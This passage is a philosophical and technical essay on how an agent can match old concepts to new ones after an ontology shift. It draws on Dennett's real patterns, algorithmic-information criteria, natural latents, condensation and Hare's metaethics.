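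Projectibility excludes summaries that merely fit the data already collected, such as a table that pairs each past input with its output. The bars, for example, must continue outside the frame. The condition on encoding keeps Dennett's idea but measures computing steps. The last condition is meant to exclude redundant patterns, which we could ignore without losing any information. For example, a list that already includes "glider" should not also include "glider or teapot".

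Suñé and Martínez show that the last condition doesn't do this. They measure complexity by program length, the more common measure. Let $K(D)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the data $D$, and $K(D \mid P)$ the length of the shortest program that prints $D$ when given $P$ as input. Their data consist of one string printed twice. The string has three random parts, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, of 200 megabytes each, so $K(D)$ is about 600 megabytes and $K(D \mid A_1)$ is about 400 megabytes.

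Now let $Q$ be $A_1$ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. A program that has $Q$ also needs 400 megabytes, because it can throw the noise away. $Q$ is plainly redundant, but the definition excludes it only if some shorter pattern reproduces *all* of $D$, and nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can. So $Q$ counts as real. Suñé and Martínez propose instead that $Q$ is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern $P$ for which

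$$K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P).$$

In words, $Q$ does nothing to shorten the description once $P$ is available.

### From existence to identity

All these definitions specify when a pattern exists. An agent in an ontology shift needs to know when a pattern in its new model is the *same* as one in its old model, and it can't determine this by counting bits. In a city's records, the weekday rush hour and the summer thunderstorms might each save exactly 10,000 bits, but they are different things. The strings $A_1$ and $A_2$ also save 200 megabytes each and have nothing in common. Suñé and Martínez likewise distinguish the same amount of information from the same items of information.

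Their test becomes a criterion of identity if we apply it in both directions. An old concept $C$ and a candidate $P$ capture the same regularity in $D$ if

$$K(D \mid C, P) = K(D \mid C) = K(D \mid P) < K(D).$$

Two patterns count as the same if each shortens the description of the data and neither shortens it further once the other is used. $A_1$ and $A_2$ fail this test, because either one alone leaves 400 megabytes to describe and using both leaves 200. $A_1$ and the padded string $Q$ pass, because using both leaves 400 megabytes, the same as using either alone. An agent should then prefer the simpler of the two, or it may start to value the padding.

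This criterion is too strict for most ontology shifts, because a better model usually compresses the data further. The nuclear concept of carbon, for example, helps predict radioactive decay, which the atomic concept didn't. Requiring only that the candidate make the old concept redundant would be too loose. A complete record of the data would then count as the old concept of carbon, since the old concept adds nothing to it. A sensible compromise is to choose the candidate that captures everything the old concept did and adds as little as possible. Golovko (2022), in *J. Ladyman, D. Dennett and E.J. Lowe*, defends a similar idea about the electron. He thinks it survives scientific revolutions as a pattern because parts of its old definition reappear in the new one.

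The comparison also depends on how much detail matters. Dennett describes three attitudes to noise. Someone who wants an exact copy will treat two pictures with 25 per cent noise as different, because different dots are wrong. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where, will treat them as the same. Someone who ignores noise will treat the picture with 10 per cent noise as the same as those two. Similarly, a jeweller may care about tiny flaws in a diamond that a maker of drill bits can ignore. The data alone don't determine which standard is right.

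### Two observers who both make money

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bar code and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is much more complicated, but he expects to be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Both get rich, so although Brown may say that his pattern is more real, Jones may answer that he earns as much with less effort.

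Brown needs 0.29 bits per dot and Jones needs 0.91. If Brown's rule takes 600 more bits to state, his total description is shorter than Jones's after about 950 dots. His rule already includes the bars, so Jones's pattern is redundant for anyone who has Brown's.

Dennett's harder case has no such overlap. Jones and Brown now have rival accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most points but sometimes lead to different predictions, such as what she will order for dinner or whether she will kill herself. Sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, with no pattern in their successes that would help either to improve. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" and no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs.

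The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because the accounts can lead to different predictions.

The two-way criterion supports Dennett. Suppose Jones and Brown predict the answers to yes-or-no questions about what Ella will do, with both answers equally common. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Someone with only one set of predictions needs 0.47 bits per question to record what Ella does. Someone with both sets needs about 0.26, because the predictions are almost certainly right when they agree. So Jones and Brown have captured different regularities, even though each set of predictions saves the same number of bits. By contrast, someone who already has a temperature in Fahrenheit would save no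 bits by also having it in Celsius.

Suppose a friend wants Ella to have whatever she wants, and his improved model of her contains both accounts. One implies that she wants the steak, and the other that she wants the lobster. If both match his old concept of her equally well, that concept has split, and compression gives him no reason to favour either account. Combining them doesn't help him choose her dinner, because the combined prediction is fifty-fifty wherever they disagree. Dennett says the observer may choose a pattern on practical grounds. That is fine for a gambler, but if the friend chooses the more convenient account, what he counts as Ella's wants will depend on what is convenient for him.

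### Dependence on language, data and computing power

The length of the shortest program for some data depends on the programming language. Suñé and Martínez give the standard reply that switching languages changes this length by no more than a constant, whatever the data, because a program in one language can always run in another with a translator of fixed length. This reply works well for large bodies of data but not for small savings. The bar code saved only 77 bits at 33 per cent noise, and a translator could easily be longer than that, so whether the bars count as a pattern at all might depend on the language.

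The two-way criterion treats "green" and Goodman's "grue" as the same concept, because neither adds anything to the other on the emeralds examined so far. Preferring the shorter definition doesn't separate them, because which definition is shorter depends on the vocabulary. Projectibility would separate them, but only after the date in the definition of "grue" has passed.

A limit on program length may be more useful for excluding contrived translations. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the system has it. This limits how complicated a map may be, and would exclude many of the elaborate maps that can match any algorithm to any neural network. What counts as short varies somewhat with the programming language.

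The choice of data matters more than the choice of language. Suñé and Martínez point out that anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by writing it down twice and calling the result a data set. They therefore require data from actual research, but leave open what that includes. Results can differ even between genuine data sets. The concept "witch" does nothing to shorten a description of disease records, but it might considerably shorten a description of a witch court's records, because it predicts whom the neighbours will accuse next. The criterion correctly finds no successor for "witch" in the disease records, but in the court records it returns a class of accused people.

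Ladyman answers that scientists accept an object when it shows up in several independent kinds of data. Physicists and chemists agreed on atoms after different experiments gave matching values for the number of atoms in a sample. Geologists accepted tectonic plates when magnetic measurements of the ocean floor supported the evidence from rocks and fossils. He thinks the Game of Life is a misleading example because its cells are the only data. An agent can likewise require a candidate to match the old concept in many kinds of data. For example, measurements on the Moon would have separated mass from weight. But people before Newton couldn't derive definite predictions about the Moon from their concept, so such measurements could show that mass and weight differ without showing which one people had meant.

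The rule of the Game of Life determines every later frame from the first, so the shortest description of a long history is just the rule and the first frame. Listing a glider's five live cells in that frame takes about 100 bits, while "a glider here, heading that way" takes 24. Describing them as a glider therefore saves about 76 bits in total, however long the history is. The main benefit is the calculation it avoids, which Ladyman and Ross can take into account because logical depth counts computational steps.

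Even if gliders are real because they save work, they shouldn't become less real as computers get faster. Otherwise, an agent could lose interest in something it values just because its processor improved. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) recounts Dennett's answer for the case of human minds. Alien scientists who could predict a person atom by atom would still be missing something if they didn't know that a much simpler prediction was available, because that simpler prediction exists whether or not anyone needs it. Ladyman and Ross similarly refer to what is physically possible, not to the computers anyone happens to have.

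An agent still has to discover the regularities with its own computer, and no program can calculate $K$ for every string. The agent can find a short description, but it usually can't prove that there is no shorter one. So it can never be quite sure that two concepts add nothing to each other, and any judgment that they are the same is provisional.

### Patterns at several grains

A sealed box of water contains about $10^{24}$ molecules, and describing their positions and velocities takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ numbers. The box also contains a fluid, which physicists describe with a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. Wallace argues that the fluid is a real pattern in the molecules. Physicists can derive the equations of fluid flow from the behaviour of the molecules, and in the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to the slowest variations in how the molecules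 are distributed.

*The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) objects that such patterns are real only relative to a margin of error. If small black and white squares roughly form a large checkerboard, a theory that allows some error can include the checkerboard, but a fundamental theory of everything allows none and would leave it out. Ladyman accepts that what exists depends on scale, and adds that the world determines which approximations work at which scale. For example, geologists agree about the major tectonic plates even though nobody can define them to the millimetre.

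That seems a good reply about existence, but identity is harder, because one set of data can contain patterns at many scales. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) uses the height of the sea as an example. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge at the equator by about 20 kilometres. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add smaller differences, such as 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. An engineer who wants to keep "the sea level" from rising in a harbour means none of the large patterns, though they account for most of the variation. The best candidate for the same concept is the pattern at the scale where the old concept was used, and the agent may have to infer that scale from how it used the concept.

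McAllister draws the more radical conclusion that all patterns are equally real. He argues that any data set is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, and that every part of the data has a cause in the world. Data that one scientist treats as noise can also be evidence for another. For example, astronomers ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight until R. Elizabeth Griffin used them to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

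He also argues that compression can't identify the real patterns. Suppose a cause produces a pattern in one experiment, and that pattern gives the shortest description of the data. We could change the other causes so that, in a second experiment, a bogus pattern gives a shorter description even though the original cause is still acting. This is a problem for anyone who counts only the *best* compression as real. Dennett counts every pattern that saves bits, so for him the original pattern may still be real in the second experiment. The "bogus" pattern also has a better claim to be real there, because someone has arranged the causes to produce it.

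The criterion of identity doesn't depend on this dispute. Even if all patterns are real, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are different patterns, and an agent can still compare its old concept with each candidate. But it can't then rule out every successor to "witch" on the grounds that none is a real pattern, so it needs a minimum standard for how well a candidate must match the old concept.

Wallace has a different doubt, about what the word "real" adds. A scientist who uses a pattern to predict and explain does nothing different if she also calls it real. He thinks patterns are only part of the answer, and that the precise relation between two theories lies in the mathematics that connects them. For the box of water, that mathematics already tells an agent which features of the molecules behave like the old fluid. In most other sciences no such derivation exists, and the agent has to search for the match.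 (Research on natural latents and condensation tries to establish when two models must share a pattern in the first place.)

### One particular person

In *Everett and Structure*, an earlier paper, Wallace writes, "A tiger is any pattern which behaves as a tiger." This is a plausible account of tigers in general, but less so of a particular tiger. The concept of Ella compresses hardly any data compared with biology and psychology, which compress data about billions of people. Suñé and Martínez note that Ladyman and Ross even say a pattern that is not projectible looks just like what philosophers have traditionally called an individual. Yet people often care more about one individual than about any general kind.

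The work of Gregory Chaitin, whose definition of randomness Dennett used, contains a reply. *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory* suggests dividing the world into entities according to how much information its parts share. Two things are independent if describing them together takes as many bits as describing them separately. Ella on Monday and Ella on Tuesday are far from independent, because they have the same face, scars and memories. If those details take a million bits to describe and the data cover 10,000 days of her life, describing them once instead of every day saves almost ten billion bits. This saving is tiny compared with all the data in the world, but it is more than enough to identify her.

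An exact duplicate of Ella, however, would share the same million bits. Location helps tell them apart, since each follows a continuous path through space, as two identical gliders do. But suppose Ella dies and someone builds the duplicate in the same bed a moment later. Treating the two as one person would then give the shortest description of the data. Her father might still believe that his daughter is dead, and nothing about compression shows that he is wrong.

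Compression also misses things that happen only once. If Ella hummed a few random notes into a recorder as a child, there may be no description of them shorter than the recording itself. By Dennett's definition, the notes would then contain no pattern, but her father may value the recording more than anything else he owns.

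## When two models must share a variable: natural latents and condensation

The two-way compression test can show that an old concept and a candidate capture the same regularity, but it can't guarantee that a better model will contain a candidate that passes. Two recent theories guarantee this under certain conditions. Both treat a concept as a latent variable that explains why separate parts of the data are related. If the old variable explains the relationship in the right way, any new model that also explains it must contain the old variable in some form, however different its ontology.

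### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents whose models give the same probabilities to certain observations but explain them with different latent variables. The two agents can be a single agent before and after an ontology shift. The observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Suppose a jeweller has a tray of stones, half of them diamond and half glass. She chips a fragment off each end of a stone and sends one fragment to each of two laboratories, which report hardness measurements $X_1$ and $X_2$. The reports are correlated, because if one laboratory finds its fragment extremely hard, so will the other. The variable "diamond or glass" explains the correlation.

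It *mediates* between the reports, which means that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about one report from the other. If the jeweller knows that the stone is diamond, only measurement errors are left to predict, and the two laboratories make their errors independently. In symbols,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

It is also *redundant*, which means that either report is enough to work it out:

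$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. The positions of all the atoms in the stone would also mediate between the reports, but they aren't redundant, because nobody could work them out from the hardness of one fragment.

The central theorem about natural latents is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $\Lambda'$ a redundant variable, possibly from a different model. Fix a value of $\Lambda$, and let $q$ be the probability that $\Lambda'$ then has some value $v$. We can calculate $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, both calculations give $v$ with probability $q^2$. But the two calculations always agree, so this probability is also $q$. Therefore $q = q^2$, which means $q$ is 0 or 1 for every $v$, so $\Lambda$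 determines $\Lambda'$.

Suppose an agent's old concept is a natural latent, and its new model fully explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Then the old concept is a function of the new latents, because it is redundant and they mediate. The jeweller can replace atoms with nuclei, and nuclei with something nobody has thought of yet. As long as her latest model explains why the laboratories agree, there is a rule for calculating "diamond or glass" from its variables. That rule is a translation map, and it is enough for her to work out her new utility function.

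If the new latent is also natural, the theorem applies in both directions, so each variable is a function of the other, like temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. This is an exact version of the two-way compression test. A natural latent contains exactly the information that the two observations share, which determines how many bits a shared concept can save. For the jeweller's tray, that is one bit per stone, which she would state twice if she listed the two reports separately.

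### Concepts without the guarantee

Only natural latents have this guarantee. A new model may use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, and $X_1$ always counts as a mediator because once it is fixed, it can't vary with $X_2$. So if the old concept has to be a function of every mediator the new model might use, it has to be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument it has to be a function of $X_2$, so it is redundant.

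Suppose an old model explains the connection between fathers' and sons' heights by the genes they share. Neither man's height is enough to determine those genes. A new model could predict sons' heights directly from their fathers' heights and assign the same probability to every pair of heights without containing anything from which to calculate the shared genes. The new model might still contain the old concept if it also had to explain blood tests and family trees, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this from the heights alone.

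Redundancy is a strict condition because it requires a feature that the two observations always share exactly. If every combination of a father's and a son's height is possible, no feature of height qualifies, except trivial ones that are the same for everybody. The same is true of any two measurements that can occur in every combination, so many data sets have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

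### Temperature and a biased coin

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If we divide the gas into regions that are tiny but still contain a huge number of molecules, measurements on any one region give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is very nearly redundant. It also nearly mediates between regions that are some distance apart. The molecules move chaotically, so once we know the temperature, the details of one region tell us almost nothing about the other.

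For approximate cases, we can measure in bits how far each condition fails. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{red}$ is the average number of bits it takes to state $\Lambda'$ to someone who knows only one of the observations. The mediation error $\epsilon_{med}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those we would get by treating $X_1$ and $X_2$ as independent given $\Lambda$. With two observations, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda$ has the limit

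$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}.$$

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether each batch was mostly heads. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority.

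The exceptions come from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so only coins with a bias between 0.47 and 0.53 leave the other batch's majority in real doubt. They make up 6 per cent of the possibilities, and stating the majority for one of them takes up to a bit, so the average should be around 0.06 bits. The exact figure is 0.058. The mediation error is zero, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within $2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a more careful proof halves this limit, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

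Redundancy also depends on how Carol divides the data. One flip gives very little information about a coin's bias, so the bias is far from redundant if each flip counts as a separate observation. It becomes nearly redundant only when she groups the flips into large batches.

Natural latents may also explain why different minds arrive at the same concepts. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. So a brain or program has a reason to use one if it must predict one part of the world from another with little room to pass information between them, or if it must cope when some of its inputs are missing. Wentworth and Lorell expect this convergence but don't claim to have proved it. It would help explain where children get the ranking of possible meanings that lets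 them learn "cat" from a handful of cats.

### Condensation

A world model contains many concepts, some more general than others, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with a whole system of latent variables at once. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The system is judged only by how much text the clerk fetches, and less is better.

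Suppose the answers about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both depend on differential equations. If each notebook explained differential equations separately, a visitor who asked about both subjects would have to read the explanation twice. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. Ordinary compression aims only to make the whole library short, and the shortest library may be an unreadable jumble. Condensation favors a library where visitors can quickly find the few things relevant to their question, which forces the information into meaningful parts.

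In the mathematical version, the questions are "given variables" $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the notebooks are latent variables. Write $Y_A$ for the latent tagged with the set of questions $A$. The latents tagged with a question must together be enough to answer it. For a visitor who asks the set of questions $Q$, the *conditioned score* is

$$\sum_{A \text{ overlaps } Q} H(Y_A \mid \text{all latents above } Y_A),$$

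where the latents above $Y_A$ are those tagged with everything in $A$ and something more. Each term counts only what a notebook adds to the ones above it, because the clerk always fetches those as well. The notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore assume that its reader has the one on differential equations.

No system of notebooks can score less than $H(X_Q)$, the information in the answers. A system that achieves this minimum for every set of questions is a *perfect condensation*.

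Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three more fair coins then pick three words on that topic, each of them "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The three words contain four bits of information: one for the topic and one more for each word. This is what it costs to answer questions about them under three filing systems:

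| Words asked about | Bits in the answer | No separate notebook for the topic | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system that tags the topic with all three words is perfect. In the last column, the notebook for word 1 must also include the topic, so visitors who ask about word 1 and another word read the topic twice.

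### What corresponds

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond to each other. The theorem matches each latent together with everything above it, rather than each latent alone.

Kirchner's word example shows why. Suppose one agent's latent for word 1 records whether the word is one of "cat" and "hammer" or one of "dog" and "saw". Another agent's latent records whether it is one of "cat" and "saw" or one of "dog" and "hammer". Each latent takes one bit and gives the exact word when combined with the topic, so both agents have perfect condensations. Yet the two latents are independent of each other when the topic is unknown. Knowing only that the word is "cat" or "hammer" leaves even odds on the other agent's latent, while also knowing the topic determines it.

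Everyday concepts can differ in the same way. One model of a child might record how far she is above or below the average height for her age, while another records her height in centimetres. Given her age, each determines the other. If a parent wanted her to be tall for her age and then adopted the second model, no single variable would represent what he wanted. He would have to calculate how tall she is for her age from her height and age.

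Perfect condensation also requires the two earlier properties. Each latent must be recoverable from any one of the given variables it is tagged with, and latents may depend on one another only through the latents above them. A natural latent is the simplest case, in which one latent is tagged with every given variable and each variable's remaining details are tagged with that variable alone.

In a richer example, 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. One could model the points as a sequence in which each point depends on all the earlier ones. Someone who asks about all 36 points then reads nothing extra, but someone who asks only about the last point has to read the whole sequence. The theory favours a model with one variable for the common shape, one for the centre of each group and one for the centre of each cluster, because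 it does well on almost any question. A person would probably pick out the same variables by eye. The model isn't quite perfect, because a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

Some data can't be condensed well, as Demski notes. Suppose two fair coins land on a table, and a lamp lights up if they match. Knowing one of the three facts (how each coin landed and whether the lamp is on) gives no information about either of the others, but any two of them determine the third. Only a constant could be read from two of the facts separately, so the facts have no shared variable to file. With three separate notebooks, a visitor who asks about everything has to read three bits to learn two. Tagging the coins' notebooks with the lamp as well would fix this, but then a visitor who asks only about the lamp has to read two bits to learn one. Many ordinary facts depend on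 combinations like this. For example, whether a key opens a door depends on both the key and the lock.

### Weaker conditions and looser correspondence

Perfect condensation requires each single observation to reveal every latent it is tagged with. That rules out the bias of a coin, since one flip can't reveal it. Work in 2026 developed a weaker condition, *almost perfect condensation*, which requires only that a latent can be nearly worked out from some minimum number of the observations it bears on. For example, suppose someone draws biased dice from a bag, and each observation is the sum of two dice rolled once each. A large number of sums reveals how the dice are biased, though no single sum does.

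If any two latents also bear on clearly different sets of observations, the latents of two such systems match one to one. Otherwise, each latent in one system corresponds to a small group of latents in the other. In a photograph of a tree, for example, one latent might describe the shape of the whole tree and another the shape of a branch. If the branch is small, someone can leave it out and still work out the shape of the tree. If the branch takes up half the picture, no minimum number of observations will clearly separate the two latents, and different models may divide the information between "tree" and "branch" differently.

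A random walk is a clear case of few-to-one correspondence. Someone flips a coin before every step and moves one pace left or right, for 1,000 steps. A record of the walk could start with the walker's position at step 500, because the steps before and after that point are independent once we know the position. It could then divide each half the same way, at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Another reasonable record could start at step 400. The first record's variable for step 500 has no single counterpart of the same importance in the second, but a few neighbouring entries nearly determine it. Someone who knows the positions at steps 490 and 510 can place the walker at step 500 to within two or three paces, while a guess without a record would typically be off by about 22.

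An agent could still use this kind of correspondence, since a translation map can take several new variables as its input, but it shouldn't expect any single new variable to match its old concept. We don't yet know how far the pattern extends to other data with structure at every scale, such as data from physicists' models of a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism.

### Do separately trained models converge?

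Artificial neural networks provide a rough test of whether different learners form the same concepts. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. Their best-known evidence was that image models and language models arrange matching pictures and captions in increasingly similar ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of this apparent global convergence reflects scale, because networks with more dimensions and layers score higher on the usual similarity measures even when there is nothing to match. They shuffled the pairs to estimate the score expected by chance. After they corrected for it, the correlation across 204 pairs of models between a language model's ability and a standard measure of global similarity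 fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement about which items are close neighbours held up, with a correlation near 0.85, but agreement about how far apart they are did not. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that the networks also agree about which links hold the whole data set together, though they too find much weaker agreement about distances. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that image and language models agree better about broad classes than about the fine ordering within a class. These results are fair evidence that networks share coarse distinctions, such as the one between dogs and cars, but much weaker evidence that they share particular variables, because two networks can arrange the same items similarly without any variable in one being a function of variables in the other.

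### Agreement on the observations

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the old and new models give the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$. This is awkward for an ontology shift, since agents often adopt a new model because it predicts something different. However, the agent can choose observations on which the two models agree and apply the theorem to those.

Newton's and Einstein's theories, for example, make almost identical predictions about slow bodies. Two separate experiments on the same slow body, such as a collision and a measurement with a spring, each reveal its mass, and their results are otherwise independent. So mass is approximately a natural latent over the two experiments, and relativity has to contain it. But relativity contains two versions of it, rest mass and relativistic mass. The theorem guarantees that Newton's "mass" has a successor, but it doesn't determine which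 one the agent should choose, because the two differ only where the old and new theories disagree.

The same limit applies to all novel cases. In these theorems, when one variable is a function of another, the relationship holds with probability 1 under probabilities that both models accept, so cases with zero probability don't count. If every dog in the shared observations has molecules of the usual handedness, then "healthy" and "healthy, with molecules of the usual handedness" are functions of each other and count as the same concept under the theorems. The theorems therefore have the same main problem as the extension criterion, though they do give a principled reason for preferring some candidates within the familiar cases.

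Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a similar result for programs that predict text. The simplest program that predicts as well as possible keeps exactly the distinctions between states of the world that affect its training text. It does worse than it could have on any later task that depends on a finer distinction. For example, a perfect chemist whose observations never included radioactive decay could treat carbon-12 and carbon-14 as the same thing and lose nothing until decay began to matter.

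The agents must also agree on how to divide their data into variables. In condensation, a latent is relevant only to the given variables that someone has chosen, as Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and Relevance*. The agents must agree that these variables exist, but they can disagree about their values. Eisenstat avoids calling the variables "observable" because dividing up observations already imposes a conceptual scheme.

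Kirchner's experiments show how much the results depend on how the text is divided into variables. He treated the word at each position in a passage as a given variable and searched for shared concepts using the internal states of small language models. He found some in 50,000 openings of children's stories, including a variable that registered the phrase "once upon a time there was a" and so carried information about all eight words. In random passages from the web, no method found anything that saved more than about a tenth of a bit. Those passages had topics and grammar, but the fifth word of a random passage has no particular role, so nothing connected the positions. Kirchner has not yet tested the theorem's prediction that two good condensations of the same text agree with each other.

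Demski describes a related problem with the version of condensation that uses actual strings of 0s and 1s. Recording one coin flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999 per cent of the time. A notebook about the coin's bias therefore saves no space, so this version of the theory gives no reason to have a concept of bias. It does give one if the flips are grouped first, or if common symbols can count as shorter than rare ones.

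According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would rather explain how agents can share concepts without assuming that the world has one correct set of them. Demski adds that Eisenstat's own mathematics nevertheless implies a single correct set of latents whenever a good condensation exists. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the agent chooses the given variables. Once two agents have settled which questions they want to answer, the data may leave them little freedom over their concepts, but the data don't determine the questions. An ontology shift that changes the questions removes the common starting point that both theories need.

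### Using the function, and its errors

The old concept can be a function of the new latents without being the same as any one of them, just as a complete description of the molecules in a gas determines its temperature. The function might also be hard to find. The theorem would still hold for a model that stored all its variables in a secret code, and neither theory accounts for how much computation it takes to get the answer.

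Natural latents offer a practical way around this. The jeweller already had a rule for reading a laboratory report to tell diamond from glass. She can use the new model to simulate a report for a given state, then apply her old rule to it. If the conditions hold exactly, every report the new model could produce for that state gives the same answer, so one simulation is enough. She doesn't need to understand the new variables. The method also fixes which value of the new variable means "diamond", so it can't reverse her preference, as matching structure alone might. It fails in states where her old rule fails, for instance if someone makes a glass as hard as diamond.

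The approximate theorem has a different weakness, which is that it limits only the average error. Suppose the old concept is a yes-or-no variable, and someone who knows the new latents still has an average of 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it. If that uncertainty is spread evenly, the best translation is wrong in about 1.6 per cent of cases. But the translation could also be certain in 88 per cent of cases and no better than a coin toss in the other 12 per cent, which would make it wrong in 6 per cent of all cases.

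Carol's coin has this second pattern. Her two batches have different majorities only about 1.8 per cent of the time overall, but that rate is almost zero for a clearly biased coin and half for a fair one. If a casino has already thrown out its badly biased coins, "comes up mostly heads" is nearly useless for describing the ones it kept, even though the average error over all possible coins is tiny.

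An agent with a goal can make the problem worse by what it chooses to do. Suppose the jeweller's translation counts one of sixty kinds of glass as diamond. On a tray with equal numbers of each kind, the error is about 1.6 per cent. But if she orders a machine to produce as much "diamond" as it can, and that kind of glass is cheaper to make than diamond, the machine will make only that glass.

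## Same place in the agent's decisions

The jeweller's mistranslation of "diamond" mattered most when she gave an order based on it. The decision criterion compares concepts by their role in such decisions.

To make this exact, take the agent's old goal, put the candidate $d$ in the place of the old concept $c$, and leave the rest of the goal alone. Write $a \succeq_c b$ if the agent liked option $a$ at least as much as option $b$ under its old model, and $a \succeq_d b$ if it does so under the new model with $d$ in place. The candidate is the old concept if

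$$a \succeq_d b \iff a \succeq_c b$$

for every pair of options in some set $K$. A looser version compares only the option that comes out on top. A stricter one also compares how much better one option is than another, which matters when the agent has to take risks.

An agent that wants diamonds, for instance, prefers a large diamond to a small one, and either to a glass bead. It will keep these preferences if its goal is now defined in terms of lattices of six-proton nuclei, but not if it is now defined in terms of glass. The criterion's result depends heavily on which choices belong to $K$, and the main objections to the criterion concern how to choose them.

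### Translating a word that commends

The idea comes from metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands among cannibals with a phrase book that gives their word for "good". Both he and the cannibals use the word to commend people and things, but he applies it to the meek and gentle, while they apply it to bold, burly people who collect a lot of scalps.

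The missionary and the cannibals disagree about whom to admire, and they can express this disagreement using the phrase book's translation. If we translated by extension instead, the phrase book would be wrong, and the cannibals' word would mean something like "warlike". The missionary would then be misusing their word when he called a gentle man good, and they would have nothing to argue about.

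The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes a statement's descriptive meaning, which lies in the facts that make it correct, from its prescriptive meaning, which lies in its link to action. Hare held that anyone who sincerely agrees that a person ought to do something has an overriding desire for that person to do it. "Good" gains some descriptive meaning wherever people agree on standards, so "a good knife" suggests a sharp one. In the story, the missionary and the cannibals share the prescriptive meaning of "good" but not its descriptive meaning.

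Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, thought this left speakers too free. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, which summarises part of a book by Hare's son, recounts their dispute. Foot found the claim that running around a tree right-handed is morally wrong unintelligible, whereas Hare thought it was merely mistaken. She also pointed to shameless people, who judge that an act is wrong and do it without a qualm. Hare replied that such people are probably rejecting conventional morality, and that they make a defective kind of moral judgment. Foot seems right that a shameless person can fully understand an accusation of wrongdoing. If so, a concept can stay the same after it has stopped influencing someone's decisions.

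Her objection is much stronger for "diamond" than for "good". A jeweller who loves diamonds and an assistant who can't stand them have the same concept of a diamond, though it affects their choices in opposite ways. Conversely, if one agent collects as many diamonds as it can and another collects as many stamps, "diamond" and "stamp" have the same place in their decisions, but nobody would translate one word as the other. People can agree on what a diamond is before deciding whether they want one. It is at least plausible that users of "good" have only its link to choice in common.

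### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this contrast to argue against Richard Boyd's view that "good", like "water", refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word through suitable causes. Väyrynen sets out their argument and replies to it in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*.

Suppose people on Earth tend to call an option "good" if it maximises overall happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth tend to do so if they could will it as a universal law. In both places, people normally do what they call good, give it special weight when deciding what to do, and resent those who don't act on it. Now a visitor from Earth says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a local says it would not.

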